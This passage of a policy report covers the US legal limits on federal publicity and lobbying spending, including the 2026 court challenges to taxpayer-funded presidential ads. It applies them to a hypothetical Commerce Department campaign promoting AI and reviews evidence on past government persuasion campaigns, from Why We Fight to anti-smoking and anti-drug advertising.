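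A second lobbying ban in spending laws, which GAO polices, covers publications and broadcasts "designed to support or defeat legislation pending before the Congress". GAO finds a violation only when an agency clearly appeals to the public to contact members of Congress. In 2015, GAO found that the EPA had violated this ban too, because its blog linked to pages where environmental groups urged readers to write to Congress while bills to block the water rule were pending. GAO held the EPA responsible for linking to the appeal even though the agency had not written it.

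The publicity expert rule (5 U.S.C. 3107) dates from 1913, when Congress, after a federal roads office had advertised for a press agent, barred agencies from paying a "publicity expert" unless it had appropriated money specifically for that purpose. The statute doesn't define the term. GAO applies it to people whose job is to praise the agency, not to those who explain its work. Almost any press officer can claim to explain, so the rule has had little effect. A campaign with creators, a slogan and an advertising agency looks like what the 1913 Congress disliked, but a critic would be unwise to rely on the rule to challenge it.

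| Rule | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose statute | Spending money on something Congress did not fund | GAO; courts, if someone has standing | A ruling, or an order to stop |
| Propaganda rider | Self-aggrandizement, purely partisan material, covert propaganda | GAO; courts, if someone has standing | A ruling and a report to Congress, or an order to stop |
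| Lobbying rider | Urging the public to contact Congress about a pending bill | GAO | A ruling and a report to Congress |
| Anti-Lobbying Act | Substantial paid campaigns to press officials through the public | Justice Department | Civil penalties, in theory |
| Publicity expert rule | Paying people to extol the agency | GAO | Very little so far |

GAO cannot fine anyone or make an agency follow its rulings. When an agency has spent money Congress forbade it to spend, GAO usually concludes that the agency has also broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending more than Congress has provided. The head of the agency must then report to the president and Congress. The report is embarrassing, and appropriators can cut the agency's budget, but only long after the advertisements have run. Courts played almost no part in enforcing the rider until 2026.

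### The president's advertisements in 2026

In late September 2026 the Trump administration began running campaign-style advertisements on broadcast and cable television. Each ended with the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". According to *Taxpayer Funded Ads* (Henderson, 2026), one reused a clip from the president's 2024 campaign in which he warned of a "final battle" against "globalists" and "warmongers". Another celebrated the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

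The money came from the Department of Homeland Security. According to the *Complaint* (2026) by the watchdog group Common Cause and other plaintiffs, Congress had appropriated the funds for "border security, technology, and screening", but the White House budget office shifted them and allocated an additional $20 million to commemorative events related to border security. That category is meant for honoring officers who died on duty, marking anniversaries and remembering victims of crime. The next day the department signed a $20 million contract to broadcast the advertisements. The Democratic National Committee (DNC) alleges that Trump had ordered his budget director, Russell Vought, to "find a way" to pay for them (Lynch (2026), in *Democratic National Committee v. Trump*).

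A Homeland Security official told the court that the money was available for "commemorating efforts and events related to border security", according to ABC News' *Judge orders the Trump administration to cancel taxpayer-funded promotional TV ads* (2026). That wording is broad and might cover an advertisement about border agents, but it does not cover one about tax cuts and socialism. The White House also called the spots public service announcements like those of earlier administrations. The plaintiffs answered that such announcements usually help people use a government program, and legal experts also doubted the comparison (Gore, Farley and Robertson, *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads*, 2026).

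Common Cause, two union groups and a Democratic candidate for the Alabama House sued in New York on October 7, the same day the DNC sued in Washington. Two days later, the Democratic Party of Wisconsin and its candidate for state treasurer filed a third suit (Bodinson (2026), in *The Democratic Party of Wisconsin v. Trump*). The plaintiffs relied on the rider and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action.

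Judge Jennifer Rochon ruled first, in New York on October 11. She issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban, and told the administration to cancel any remaining advertisements, although the Justice Department had argued that she need not act because the campaign would end that day. The government had not contested that the advertisements were "purely partisan" (Raw Story's *'Purely partisan'* (2026)), which made it much easier for her to find that they were probably illegal. Two of the advertisements still ran hundreds of times after her deadline. The Justice Department apologized and said that Homeland Security had learned of the order late, according to Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026). By the plaintiffs' count, the advertisements had already run 13,972 times at a cost of about $12.6 million (First Amendment Encyclopedia's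 *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026)).

In Washington, Judge Loren AliKhan granted the DNC a similar order on October 28. She found a "substantial likelihood" that the DNC would win its claim against the budget office and Homeland Security, and that the spending violated the congressional ban on propaganda (Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*). Her order applied to the broadcasts and also suspended the budget office's allocation of the $20 million. It covered five advertisements and left open the claim against the White House.

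By then the campaign had moved online. Trump had said on October 5 that he and his political committee, MAGA Inc., would pay for future advertisements, and the committee began airing videos that the White House had posted. On October 30 Rochon ordered the removal of three videos from government websites and social media and barred authorized outsiders from distributing them. In one, the president promised every viewer $5,000 if Republicans won and warned of an economic depression if Democrats did. Another attacked Democrats for their votes on taxing tips, and the third cautioned against candidates aligned with socialists. She declined to block several other government videos the plaintiffs had challenged (Mollman (2026), in *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms*).

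Both judges then refused to extend their bans by preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a lawsuit continues. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and that it faces irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. On November 20 Rochon found that the plaintiffs had standing and that the dispute was still live, because the government could repeat the conduct and again finish before a court could review it. But the plaintiffs had not shown that new harm was imminent. On November 25 AliKhan reached the same result, noting that the midterms "have come and gone". The DNC had pointed to congressional runoffs in Louisiana in December and to the 2028 presidential race. AliKhan wrote that, because there is always an election somewhere, this reasoning would let the party ask for emergency relief "in perpetuity".

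In a footnote, AliKhan wrote that nothing in the decision should cast doubt on the DNC's likelihood of success, and she repeated her October finding that the spending was probably unlawful, as Henderson reported. Swenson and Bedayn (2026) reported the same in *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*. In its timeline, Public Trust Tracker mistakenly treats the ruling as a finding that the DNC was unlikely to prevail.

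The DNC's lawsuit continues without a final decision from either judge. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, referred the advertisements to GAO in late September (Dixon (2026), in *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded Pro-Trump Ads*). Bauer (2026), in *The Illegality of Trump’s Taxpayer-Funded “Public Service Announcements”*, predicted that any consequences would probably depend on Congress. So far he has been roughly right about the money, since the administration had spent more than half of it before the courts stopped the broadcasts, and a White House official said there were no immediate plans to pay it back.

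### AI advertisements that name no politician

Preliminary rulings by two trial judges do not bind other courts, but they show that private parties can get a judge to stop federal advertising under spending law. They also show that naming the government as sponsor is not enough to make an ad legal. All the television spots did so and were therefore not covert, but both judges still thought they were probably illegal.

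The source of the money would matter just as much for advertisements about AI. If the Commerce Department took its $20 million from a fund for honoring weather forecasters who have died, an advertisement promoting chatbots would be as hard to justify as a speech about Maduro. If the department used an account that covered the promotion of industry, the border-fund argument would not apply.

The partisan argument would be much weaker. Rochon blocked videos that urged viewers to favor one party, and "AI is safe and will create jobs" contains no such appeal. AI was an issue in the midterms, and the president had vocally taken a side, but officials may advertise a policy that their party also supports. The partisan argument would be stronger if the spots quoted his "hoax" posts or attacked candidates who wanted a pause. The Hatch Act, which the plaintiffs in New York also cited, separately forbids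 most federal employees from using their official authority to affect an election.

A court might not keep to GAO's three categories, because judges do not have to follow GAO and the words of the rider are broad. A critic could argue that the spots are plainly "publicity", that they would run "within the United States", and that Congress has not authorized them. The government would reply that Congress has reenacted the rider for decades knowing how GAO applies it, and that the literal reading would stop the Park Service from advertising parks. The government probably has the better argument, but neither 2026 case required a judge to choose between the two readings, because the presidential advertisements were illegal even on GAO's narrower one.

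Critics of AI would also struggle to get into court. A political party or candidate can argue that the government paid for their opponents' message just before a vote. An illustrator who has lost work to AI can argue only that the advertisements are wrong and that her taxes helped pay for them, and federal courts almost never let people sue because they object to how their taxes are spent. A group running its own advertisements against AI would have a better claim, since it could cite the money it must now spend to answer the government. Even then, it would have to show irreparable harm without being able to point to an upcoming election.

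The Justice Department also told Rochon on November 5 that salaried White House staff had made the online videos, so there had been "no diversion of appropriated funds". This argument could matter more for AI than for the president's commercials, because most official promotion of AI so far has consisted of posts by salaried staff. If the argument succeeded, the spending laws would hardly apply to those posts. GAO rejected the idea in the EPA case, and Congress probably meant to include salaries when it forbade spending "directly or indirectly".

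### State and local spending on ballot measures

State law governs spending by state and local governments, and it is strictest when a measure is on the ballot. The leading case, *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), concerned a California ballot measure to issue bonds for parks. William Penn Mott, the director of the state parks department, had used department money and staff to promote the measure, and a taxpayer sued to make him repay the cost personally.

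The California Supreme Court held that an agency may not spend public money to campaign for one side of an election without clear and explicit authority from the legislature. The court reasoned that a government that uses everyone's money to "take sides" gives some citizens an unfair advantage over others. The agency may still give voters a fair presentation of the facts. Buying bumper stickers or broadcast spots is clearly campaigning, and giving a balanced answer to a citizen's question is clearly allowed. In less clear cases, courts must look at the "style, tenor and timing" of the publication. Officials who authorize improper spending may be personally liable, but only if they failed to use due care.

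In *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009), the same court refused to limit the ban to explicit calls to vote yes or no. Salinas had used its website and regular newsletter to describe the services it would cut if voters repealed a tax on utilities. Opponents of the tax thought the city was campaigning by threat. The court allowed the material because the city used its ordinary channels, kept a moderate tone and reported decisions the council had already made.

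Massachusetts is stricter. Its highest court stopped Boston from spending money on a 1978 ballot question about property taxes and rejected the city's claim to a First Amendment right to campaign. Federal courts have been more permissive where state law does not forbid such spending. In *Kidwell v. City of Union* (2006), a federal appeals court let an Ohio city use public money to argue its side in local votes, including one on a tax levy, because the city was speaking for itself. Citizens who object to such spending therefore usually have a better chance under state law than under the U.S. Constitution.

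Suppose a California city calls a vote on banning data centers. The city could publish the expected tax revenue, water use and electricity demand in its usual newsletter, and the council could vote in public to oppose the ban. The city could not buy TV or radio ads saying that data centers bring jobs. If it had never mailed a booklet to every home before, mailing one about jobs ten days before the vote would probably be unlawful because of the timing, even if the booklet were accurate. The city should be careful with material from a developer, because paying to distribute it would be city spending.

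None of this binds the federal government. If the Commerce Department bought extra airtime in that city in the last week, *Stanson* would not apply, since it interprets California law. The Anti-Lobbying Act covers attempts to influence officials, not voters. GAO might call the spots partisan, but that label may not fit, because a measure on data centers can divide each party. These rules seem to leave a gap, which the department could close by not advertising in places with a vote pending.

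### The example campaign

Before signing a contract, the department needs a written explanation of which appropriation will pay for the advertisements and how they serve the appropriation's purpose. This will be easier to write for advertisements that send viewers to a training program than for those that only improve AI's image.

The labels have to reach the right audience. "Paid for by the U.S. Department of Commerce" should appear in each television spot. Classroom materials need the same line on the pages that pupils take home, because telling only the school district where a worksheet came from would repeat the mistake of the Medicare releases. If the department invites volunteers to repost a message, the label should be in the message itself, or it will be lost in the first repost, as the EPA's was.

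The creators are the most likely source of a violation. Whether the department controls their words matters a lot under the Free Speech Clause, but under the propaganda rider a loose arrangement is no safer than a script, since Williams had his own opinions and chose many of his own words. A platform's "paid partnership" tag would help, but viewers would probably guess that an AI company had paid. The creator should name the department aloud near the start of the video, and the contract should let the department withhold payment if she does not. This may well make the video less persuasive, but the law makes no exception for that.

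The campaign should never ask viewers to contact Congress. "Tell your senators to pass one national AI law" would violate the lobbying rider if such a bill were pending, and a $20 million campaign would far exceed the Justice Department's threshold under the Anti-Lobbying Act. Asking viewers to call a state legislator about a state AI bill could also violate the act, which has covered officials of any government since 2002. The department's website should not link to an advocacy group's page that makes these requests. The Secretary of Commerce and the president may still praise the national bill in speeches.

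If the department is unsure, it can ask GAO for a decision before spending anything. Agencies have had that right for more than a century. The decision would not bind a court and might take months, but it would be much cheaper than canceling a campaign halfway through.

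## What federal persuasion campaigns achieved

Federal agencies have tried to persuade Americans to fight, stay off drugs, quit smoking and get vaccinated, and in a few cases they paid researchers to measure whether the campaigns worked. Advertisements about smoking probably changed the behavior of hundreds of thousands of people, but an anti-marijuana campaign that cost more than $1 billion did not reduce marijuana use and may have slightly increased it.

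The evaluations vary in quality, mostly because national campaigns are hard to test. The cleanest test would show the ads to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, but these campaigns reach almost everyone. Evaluators then have to compare people who saw many of the ads with people who saw few, and those groups may have differed before the campaign began. For example, a teenager who remembers every anti-drug commercial may have stricter parents than average, or may already smoke marijuana and notice anything about it.

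### The Army's *Why We Fight* films

The War Department avoided this problem because it could decide which soldiers saw a film. In 1942 General George Marshall asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to explain the war to recruits, and Capra made seven 50-minute documentaries called *Why We Fight*. The department expected the films to teach soldiers facts, and expected those facts to make them more willing to serve. Three psychologists working on Army research, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, tested both expectations and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

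Researchers tested the film *The Battle of Britain* on 4,200 soldiers. They paired similar companies, showed the film to half the men, and a week later gave everyone an anonymous questionnaire presented as a general opinion survey. Lowery and De Fleur report in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that the film's effect shrank as the questions moved from events to feelings.

| Answer | Did not see the film | Saw the film |
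|---|---|---|
| Knew why German bombers had failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% |
| Thought the bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% |
| Thought British resistance was the real reason the invasion failed | 48% | 70% |
| Thought it important to demand unconditional surrender | 60% | 62% |
| Wanted to join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% |

One of the film's main aims was to build confidence in Britain as an ally. The two groups differed by seven percentage points when the psychologists asked whether the British were doing all they could to help win the war, and by only two or three points on several similar questions.

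The film's quality does not explain this. About 65 percent of the men called it a true picture, another 33 percent thought it essentially true but one-sided at times, and 27 percent guessed in writing that it was meant to raise their morale. Most of them liked it anyway. Hovland and his colleagues suspected that civilian news had already given recruits the attitudes the film was promoting. That may be true of attitudes toward unconditional surrender, but more than half the men still didn't want to go overseas, so the film could have changed many of their minds.

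The other films gave similar results. The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, summarized them in June 1949 as large gains in knowledge, smaller changes in opinion, and little or no effect on motivation. When the psychologists tested men again much later on one film, the men had forgotten many of the facts, but some of the changes in opinion had lasted and a few had grown.

The example campaign would attempt the kind of change the Army found hardest to produce. "AI is safe" is meant to build confidence in AI, much as the Army tried to build confidence in an ally, but the campaign would rely on a 30-second spot shown to people who can change the channel. The department could reasonably expect to teach viewers something specific, such as how to check a chatbot's answer. There is much less evidence that this would make them feel better about AI.

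### Mentioning the other side

The same team tested whether a persuader should acknowledge opposing arguments. Early in 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected Japan to collapse quickly. The psychologists prepared two radio programs in which a commentator said that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. One ran for about 15 minutes and gave only the reasons to expect a long war. The other presented the same reasons in the same way and spent four more minutes on American strengths and Japanese weaknesses, but still concluded that the war would be long.

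*The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the psychologists' account. They randomly assigned 24 platoons from eight training companies to hear one program, the other, or neither, and got usable before-and-after answers from 625 men. They subtracted the number of men who moved to a shorter estimate from the number who moved to a longer one, then subtracted the same difference for the men who had heard neither program.

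| Men | One-sided program | Two-sided program |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Had already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The two-sided program worked better on the better educated and on men who disagreed with it at the start, while the one-sided program worked better on men who already agreed. About three men in four had initially disagreed, so the two programs had almost the same effect overall. The difference among men who already agreed came mostly from a very small group without a high school diploma.

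The two-sided program also had an unplanned weakness. For political reasons, neither program could discuss whether the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan, and Moscow had made news on the subject less than a week before the test. Among men who heard the two-sided program, 23 percent wrote that it had left Russia out, compared with 13 percent of those who heard the one-sided program. Men who were counting on Russian help also gave the two-sided program lower marks for its facts. Listeners seem less willing to accept omissions from a program that claims to weigh everything.

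This is a reason for the department to admit some of AI's problems to an audience that is already wary of it, as long as it admits the ones viewers have in mind. An ad that mentioned chatbots' mistakes but left out layoffs would probably have the same trouble as the program that left out Russia.

The experiment also shows that a persuasive message can be wrong. The program that was better at winning over doubters persuaded them of a mistaken forecast. Most military experts believed the forecast when the Army broadcast it, but Japan surrendered about three months after Germany did, not two years. Officials who advertise a forecast about AI and jobs would run the same risk, and they already know that their own economists are unsure.

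### The billion-dollar campaign against marijuana

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign is the most expensive federal persuasion campaign with a thorough evaluation. Congress gave the White House drug policy office (ONDCP) $1.225 billion for it between 1998 and 2004. The office bought television, radio and print advertising, and media companies had to donate an equal amount for public service messages. The ads told young people aged 9 to 18 that most of their peers did not use drugs, taught them ways to refuse, and showed what could go wrong if they used drugs. The ads also encouraged parents to talk to their children and keep track of them.

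ONDCP expected people to notice the ads within months, change their attitudes within a year or two, and change their behavior within two or three years. It paid for an evaluation but let another agency, the National Institute on Drug Abuse, oversee it. The research company Westat received $42.7 million to conduct the evaluation, more than twice the budget of the example campaign.

Westat's interviewers visited a national sample of young people and their parents up to four times between late 1999 and mid-2004. The young people heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so that nobody else in the house would know their answers. The interviewers played campaign ads and asked respondents whether they had seen them. In later rounds they mixed in an ad that had never aired, or one meant for the other age group, to check how accurate the answers were.

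Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) reported in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* that 77 percent of young people recalled seeing or hearing at least one of the campaign's messages every week. They liked the ads, and liked the later ones more. But those who had seen more of the ads were no less likely to start using marijuana, and those who already used it were no more likely to stop.

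*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports no effect in most analyses, but some results ran counter to the campaign's aim. Young people who had seen more ads at one round of interviews were, by the next round, slightly less determined to avoid marijuana and slightly less convinced that other people disapproved of it. Those with more exposure at another round were more likely to have started using marijuana a year later. These associations were weak. The strongest was 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.22.

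The evidence that the campaign did not help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Westat ran many comparisons, and a few would have come out unfavorable by chance. But the effects on what young people thought their peers were doing were also unfavorable through most of the campaign. Perhaps seeing so many ads against marijuana led young people to think that a lot of teenagers were smoking it.

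The ads aimed at parents did better. Parents who saw more of them talked with their children about drugs more and did more activities with them, as the ads recommended. This did not produce the intended change in their children's beliefs or drug use.

ONDCP changed the campaign in October 2002, partly because of Westat's early reports. It replaced the cheerful messages with ads about the harm marijuana does, aimed them at slightly older teenagers, and tested each television ad before broadcasting it. Westat found no benefit from the new ads either.

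GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) reviewed Westat's evaluation of the campaign. Westat had no measurements from before the campaign, because the ads were already running nationwide when interviews began, and it could not randomly assign teenagers to see them. To make up for the lack of random assignment, it compared young people who, judging by their circumstances, had been about equally likely to see the ads. GAO's social scientists found this good enough to support Westat's conclusions, and GAO advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until ONDCP had evidence for an approach that worked. ONDCP objected that the study was badly suited to measuring impact and that the campaign had changed since. GAO replied that earlier changes had not helped.

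ONDCP could also cite national surveys, which showed teenage marijuana use falling between 2002 and 2004. Its officials had written in 2001 that such trends could not show whether the ads were responsible. But Kingsbury, a GAO official, told Youth Today that the office began citing those trends to Congress as evidence of success once the evaluation looked likely to disappoint. The Commerce Department would face the same temptation to credit its campaign with a favorable trend. Americans might warm to AI during the example campaign because the products improved, because of Budowich's $100 million in private advertising, or because the stock market had a good month.

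### The relaunch as "Above the Influence"

ONDCP then relaunched the campaign as "Above the Influence", which focused less on the dangers of marijuana and more on how it interferes with teenagers' goals. Two studies of the new version were more favorable.

*Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) compares 210 media markets between 2006 and 2008, using records of how much advertising ran in each, which is a better measure than asking teenagers what they remember. Among eighth-grade girls, the odds of having used marijuana in the past month were about a third lower where exposure was greater. The researchers found no significant link for boys, or for students in tenth and twelfth grade. They also found no link with the girls' drinking. This slightly strengthens the case that the ads reduced marijuana use, since girls who were simply more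 cautious in the heavily advertised markets would probably have drunk less too. A benefit that appears in one group out of six needs confirming before anyone spends another $100 million on such a campaign.

*Assessing Media Campaigns Linking Marijuana Non-Use with Autonomy and Aspirations* (Slater, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial in 20 communities of "Be Under Your Own Influence", a local program similar to the national campaign. The program had weaker effects than in an earlier trial, most plausibly because the national ads reached all the communities, including the controls. Teenagers who reported seeing more of the national ads were less likely to use marijuana.

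One objection is that ambitious teenagers may pay more attention to ads about ambition, and would have avoided marijuana anyway. In a passage reproduced by Drug Policy Facts, Slater and his colleagues replied that the evaluation of the earlier campaign had also relied on what young people remembered, yet had found either no effect or a harmful one, so relying on memory does not always make a campaign look effective. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the earlier ads did not appeal to ambition in the same way. Slater and his colleagues claimed only that their result was plausible and that the possible harm from the earlier ads had not shown up again.

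### Two campaigns about smoking

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched "Tips From Former Smokers" in 2012. In its ads, people showed how smoking had made them ill or disabled. The ads also told smokers where to get free help quitting. The first round cost about $48 million.

Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, estimated that the campaign led to 16.4 million quit attempts and about 1 million quits lasting at least six months between 2012 and 2018. The estimates come from a national survey that followed the same smokers over time.

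*Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* estimates that the campaign led to 9.15 million extra quit attempts and about 522,000 lasting quits between 2012 and 2015. The figures for every year work out to the same rate, about 4.3 extra attempts per 100 smokers in each quarter the ads aired, so the total is one average effect multiplied by the number of smokers and the time on air. The researchers calculated the lasting quits by assuming that 5.7 percent of the extra attempts succeeded.

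The estimates could still be right, and the return would be very good even if the true effects were half as large. At $48 million, the 107,000 lasting quits credited to the 2012 campaign cost about $450 each. But a small error in the 4.3 would change the totals by hundreds of thousands of people. The surveys were also observational. For *Evaluation of the National Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, which covered the 2014 ads, Neff, Patel and colleagues (2016) reinterviewed 4,248 smokers about four months after their first interview, and no group of smokers had been deliberately left out of the campaign.

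The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started "The Real Cost" in 2014 to stop teenagers from taking up smoking. Duke, Alexander and colleagues (2015), in *Youth's Awareness of and Reactions to The Real Cost*, say it targeted young people who had never smoked but were open to trying, and those who had experimented with smoking. The ads focused on tobacco's effects on the body and mind, and 89 percent of American youth were aware of at least one ad within several months of the campaign's launch.

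*Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the ads kept 348,398 people aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. The figure comes from a statistical model and is not as exact as it looks, but it is large for a campaign that cost about $250 million over that time. FDA later shifted the campaign to vaping, and its researchers estimated in 2025 that the ads had kept nearly 450,000 young people from starting to vape between 2023 and 2024.

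The vaping ads have also been tested in a randomized trial, summarized in *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes*. Noar and colleagues assigned 1,514 teenagers to watch either three Real Cost ads a week for three weeks or plain informational videos about vaping. Those who saw the ads were afterward less open to vaping and more convinced that it was harmful and addictive. This is better evidence that the ads themselves have an effect, because the researchers decided who watched, so the result cannot come from cautious teenagers choosing to watch. But the trial was short, and being less open to vaping is not the same as never starting.

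CDC and FDA staff, or the research company they hired, did most of the research on these two campaigns. By contrast, another agency supervised the evaluation of the drug office's campaign, and that evaluation was the only one to find that a campaign had failed. This does not mean the smoking results are false, but it is a reason to discount them somewhat, especially the totals.

### "We Can Do This"

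The federal health department launched the campaign "We Can Do This" in April 2021 to persuade Americans to get vaccinated against Covid-19. It advertised widely and recruited doctors and local figures to speak to their own communities. The two main accounts of what it achieved disagree sharply.

In 2024 researchers from the department and Fors Marsh, the company it had hired to run the campaign, published a benefit-cost study in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine*. They estimated that in its first year the campaign led 22.3 million people to complete their first course of vaccination, which prevented about 2.6 million infections, 244,000 hospitalizations and 52,000 deaths. They valued the benefits at about $740 billion, compared with costs of $377 million for the campaign and $7.9 billion for giving the vaccinations.

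The estimate comes from a chain of models that link advertising to vaccination, link vaccination to illness, and put a dollar value on the illness and death avoided. The later steps are fairly reliable, because the vaccines prevented a great many deaths. The link between advertising and vaccination is doubtful, because in the same months employers were requiring vaccination, new variants were frightening people, and pharmacies were making the shots easier to get. The $740 billion works out to about $14 million for each death avoided, so it depends heavily on the dollar value the model assigns to a life. The company that ran the campaign also helped evaluate it.

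In October 2024 the Republican majority of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its own report on the campaign, whose contracts had by then exceeded $900 million. The majority argued that the campaign had repeated CDC guidance that promised too much, particularly the claim that vaccinated people would not pass on the virus, which went beyond what FDA had authorized the vaccines for. In May 2021 CDC told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks indoors, and in July, as the Delta variant spread, told many of them to start again. The majority concluded that such messages had damaged trust in public health agencies.

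The committee had good evidence that the campaign overclaimed, which anyone can check by comparing the ads with the dates. Its evidence that the campaign damaged trust is weaker. Trust in health agencies did fall, but during a pandemic, amid school closures, mandates and partisan fights, and the majority did not compare people who saw many of the ads with people who saw few. It also published the report about two weeks before a presidential election.

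Both accounts could be right. An ad that promised too much could have persuaded people to get a shot that saved their lives, and then made them trust the next message less. The health department's researchers counted vaccinations for only one year, so their total would not reflect a later loss of trust. The committee looked at trust but did not estimate the lives saved. A department that promoted AI as "safe" would risk a similar loss of trust, without the benefit of lives saved.

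### What the AI campaign would lack

Half a dozen campaigns are too few to prove a rule, but they differ in ways that matter for AI.

| Campaign | What it asked for | Who delivered the message | How the audience leaned at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why We Fight* | Willingness to fight, trust in allies | The Army, through film | Mixed |
| Anti-drug campaign, 1998–2004 | Don't try marijuana, or stop | Actors and slogans | Mostly nonusers |
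| Tips From Former Smokers | Try to quit, and get free help | People ill from smoking | Many already wanted to quit |
| The Real Cost | Don't start smoking or vaping | Ads about bodily harm | Open to trying |
| We Can Do This | Get a free vaccine | Doctors, local figures | Divided |
| Example campaign | Feel better about AI | The department, paid creators | Increasingly wary |

The Tips ads encouraged smokers to quit, which many of them had wanted to do for years. ONDCP's planners knew that this existing desire matters, and wrote at the outset that media messages are better at reinforcing attitudes than at changing them. But a clear request does not guarantee success. "Don't try marijuana" is as clear as "don't try cigarettes," and the early anti-drug ads still failed. The example campaign's message, "AI is safe and will create jobs," gives viewers nothing to do, so the department could measure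 only their opinions.

The smoking ads also had unusually solid factual support from decades of medical research, and most viewers knew somebody whose life matched the story. Later events tend to confirm an accurate ad. The claim about AI and jobs is a forecast, and every layoff that a company blames on AI would give people a reason to doubt it.

Exposure matters less than advertisers think. Television buyers measure it in gross rating points, where 100 points is enough for the average person in the audience to see an ad once. By that measure, the average adult could have seen the Tips ads about 10 times in 2012 and about 59 times by the end of 2015. Unlike Tips, the anti-drug campaign failed, even though the average young person could have seen more than 600 of its ads over nearly five years, about ten times the exposure of Tips.

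Keeping a campaign going may matter more. Florida's "truth" campaign against teenage smoking began in 1998 as part of a $78 million state program. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* describes the advertising as particularly effective. The legislature nevertheless cut the budget to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and by 2003 to $1 million, which essentially ended it. A single payment of $20 million for the whole country would be smaller than Florida's cut in the first year.

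The example campaign's biggest handicap is probably its messenger. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One article, on whether an atomic submarine could be built, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across four topics, a net 23 percent of opinions moved toward the article when students trusted the source, and 6.6 percent when they did not. Students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than who had made it. The full before-and-after results come from only 61 students, and later researchers have found the disappearance of the difference hard to reproduce, so an agency should not count on viewers forgetting who paid for a campaign.

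Tobacco offers a closer comparison. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* describes two national campaigns against smoking that American teenagers were seeing around 2000. One was a national version of "truth", which attacked the tobacco companies' marketing. The other, "Think. Don't Smoke", came from the industry. In 2002 researchers, some of them from the foundation behind "truth", reported that teenagers who had seen the industry's ads felt more favorably toward tobacco companies and were more open to smoking. The researchers had an interest in that result, but it is plausible. If it is right, "Think. Don't Smoke" is a rare case of advertising that made people feel better about an industry, though it failed to discourage smoking.

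The people in the Tips ads were credible because they had nothing to sell and knew the harms from their own illnesses. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a nurse who uses it every day and describes both what it catches and what it gets wrong. The Commerce Department could hire her, but it would be paying her to support a conclusion it had already reached, and the spending laws would require the video to disclose that the government had paid for it.

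## Official campaigns for nuclear power and modified food

The smoking and drug campaigns aimed to change people's behavior, while the example campaign would only ask Americans to accept a technology. Its closest precedents are two campaigns for nuclear energy and a 2003 British debate about genetically modified (GM) crops, in which the government asked the public for its views instead of advertising to it. The nuclear advertising in Nevada almost certainly failed. There is too little evidence on Atoms for Peace, the oldest and largest of the three, to say whether it worked.

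### Atoms for Peace

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The speech led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and to a large publicity effort. The U.S. Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, distributed the speech in many languages and sent films and traveling exhibitions around the world. In 1955, the United States displayed a working reactor at a scientific conference in Geneva. Disney's program *Our Friend the Atom* aired in the United States in 1957.

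Besides publicity, the campaign included training foreign scientists and helping dozens of countries obtain research reactors. One was Japan, where officials and power companies later treated a serious accident as nearly impossible.

Eisenhower's government wanted to look more generous than the Soviet Union and to calm allies who feared nuclear war, while its own stockpile grew from roughly 1,000 nuclear weapons to roughly 20,000. An analysis in Gazette Nucléaire, a French newsletter critical of nuclear power, argues that Cold War propaganda sped up the first American commercial reactor more than economics did. It quotes C. G. Suits, a General Electric vice president, who said in 1950 that atomic electricity would be "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors,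 predicted electricity "too cheap to meter".

The polling evidence is limited. The Council of State Governments' 1994 review, *Public Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management Decisions*, cites surveys from the Atoms for Peace years collected by the historian Spencer Weart. About a quarter of Americans were firmly afraid of nuclear power, and two-thirds thought first of destruction when they heard the word "atom". One woman near the new Brookhaven laboratory in New York wondered whether its radiation could make her pregnant.

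These numbers describe opinion during the campaign, so they cannot show what the campaign changed. Nobody compared people who had seen the exhibitions with similar people who had not. The question about the word "atom" is also a poor measure of what people wanted, because someone could think of Hiroshima first and still welcome a power plant.

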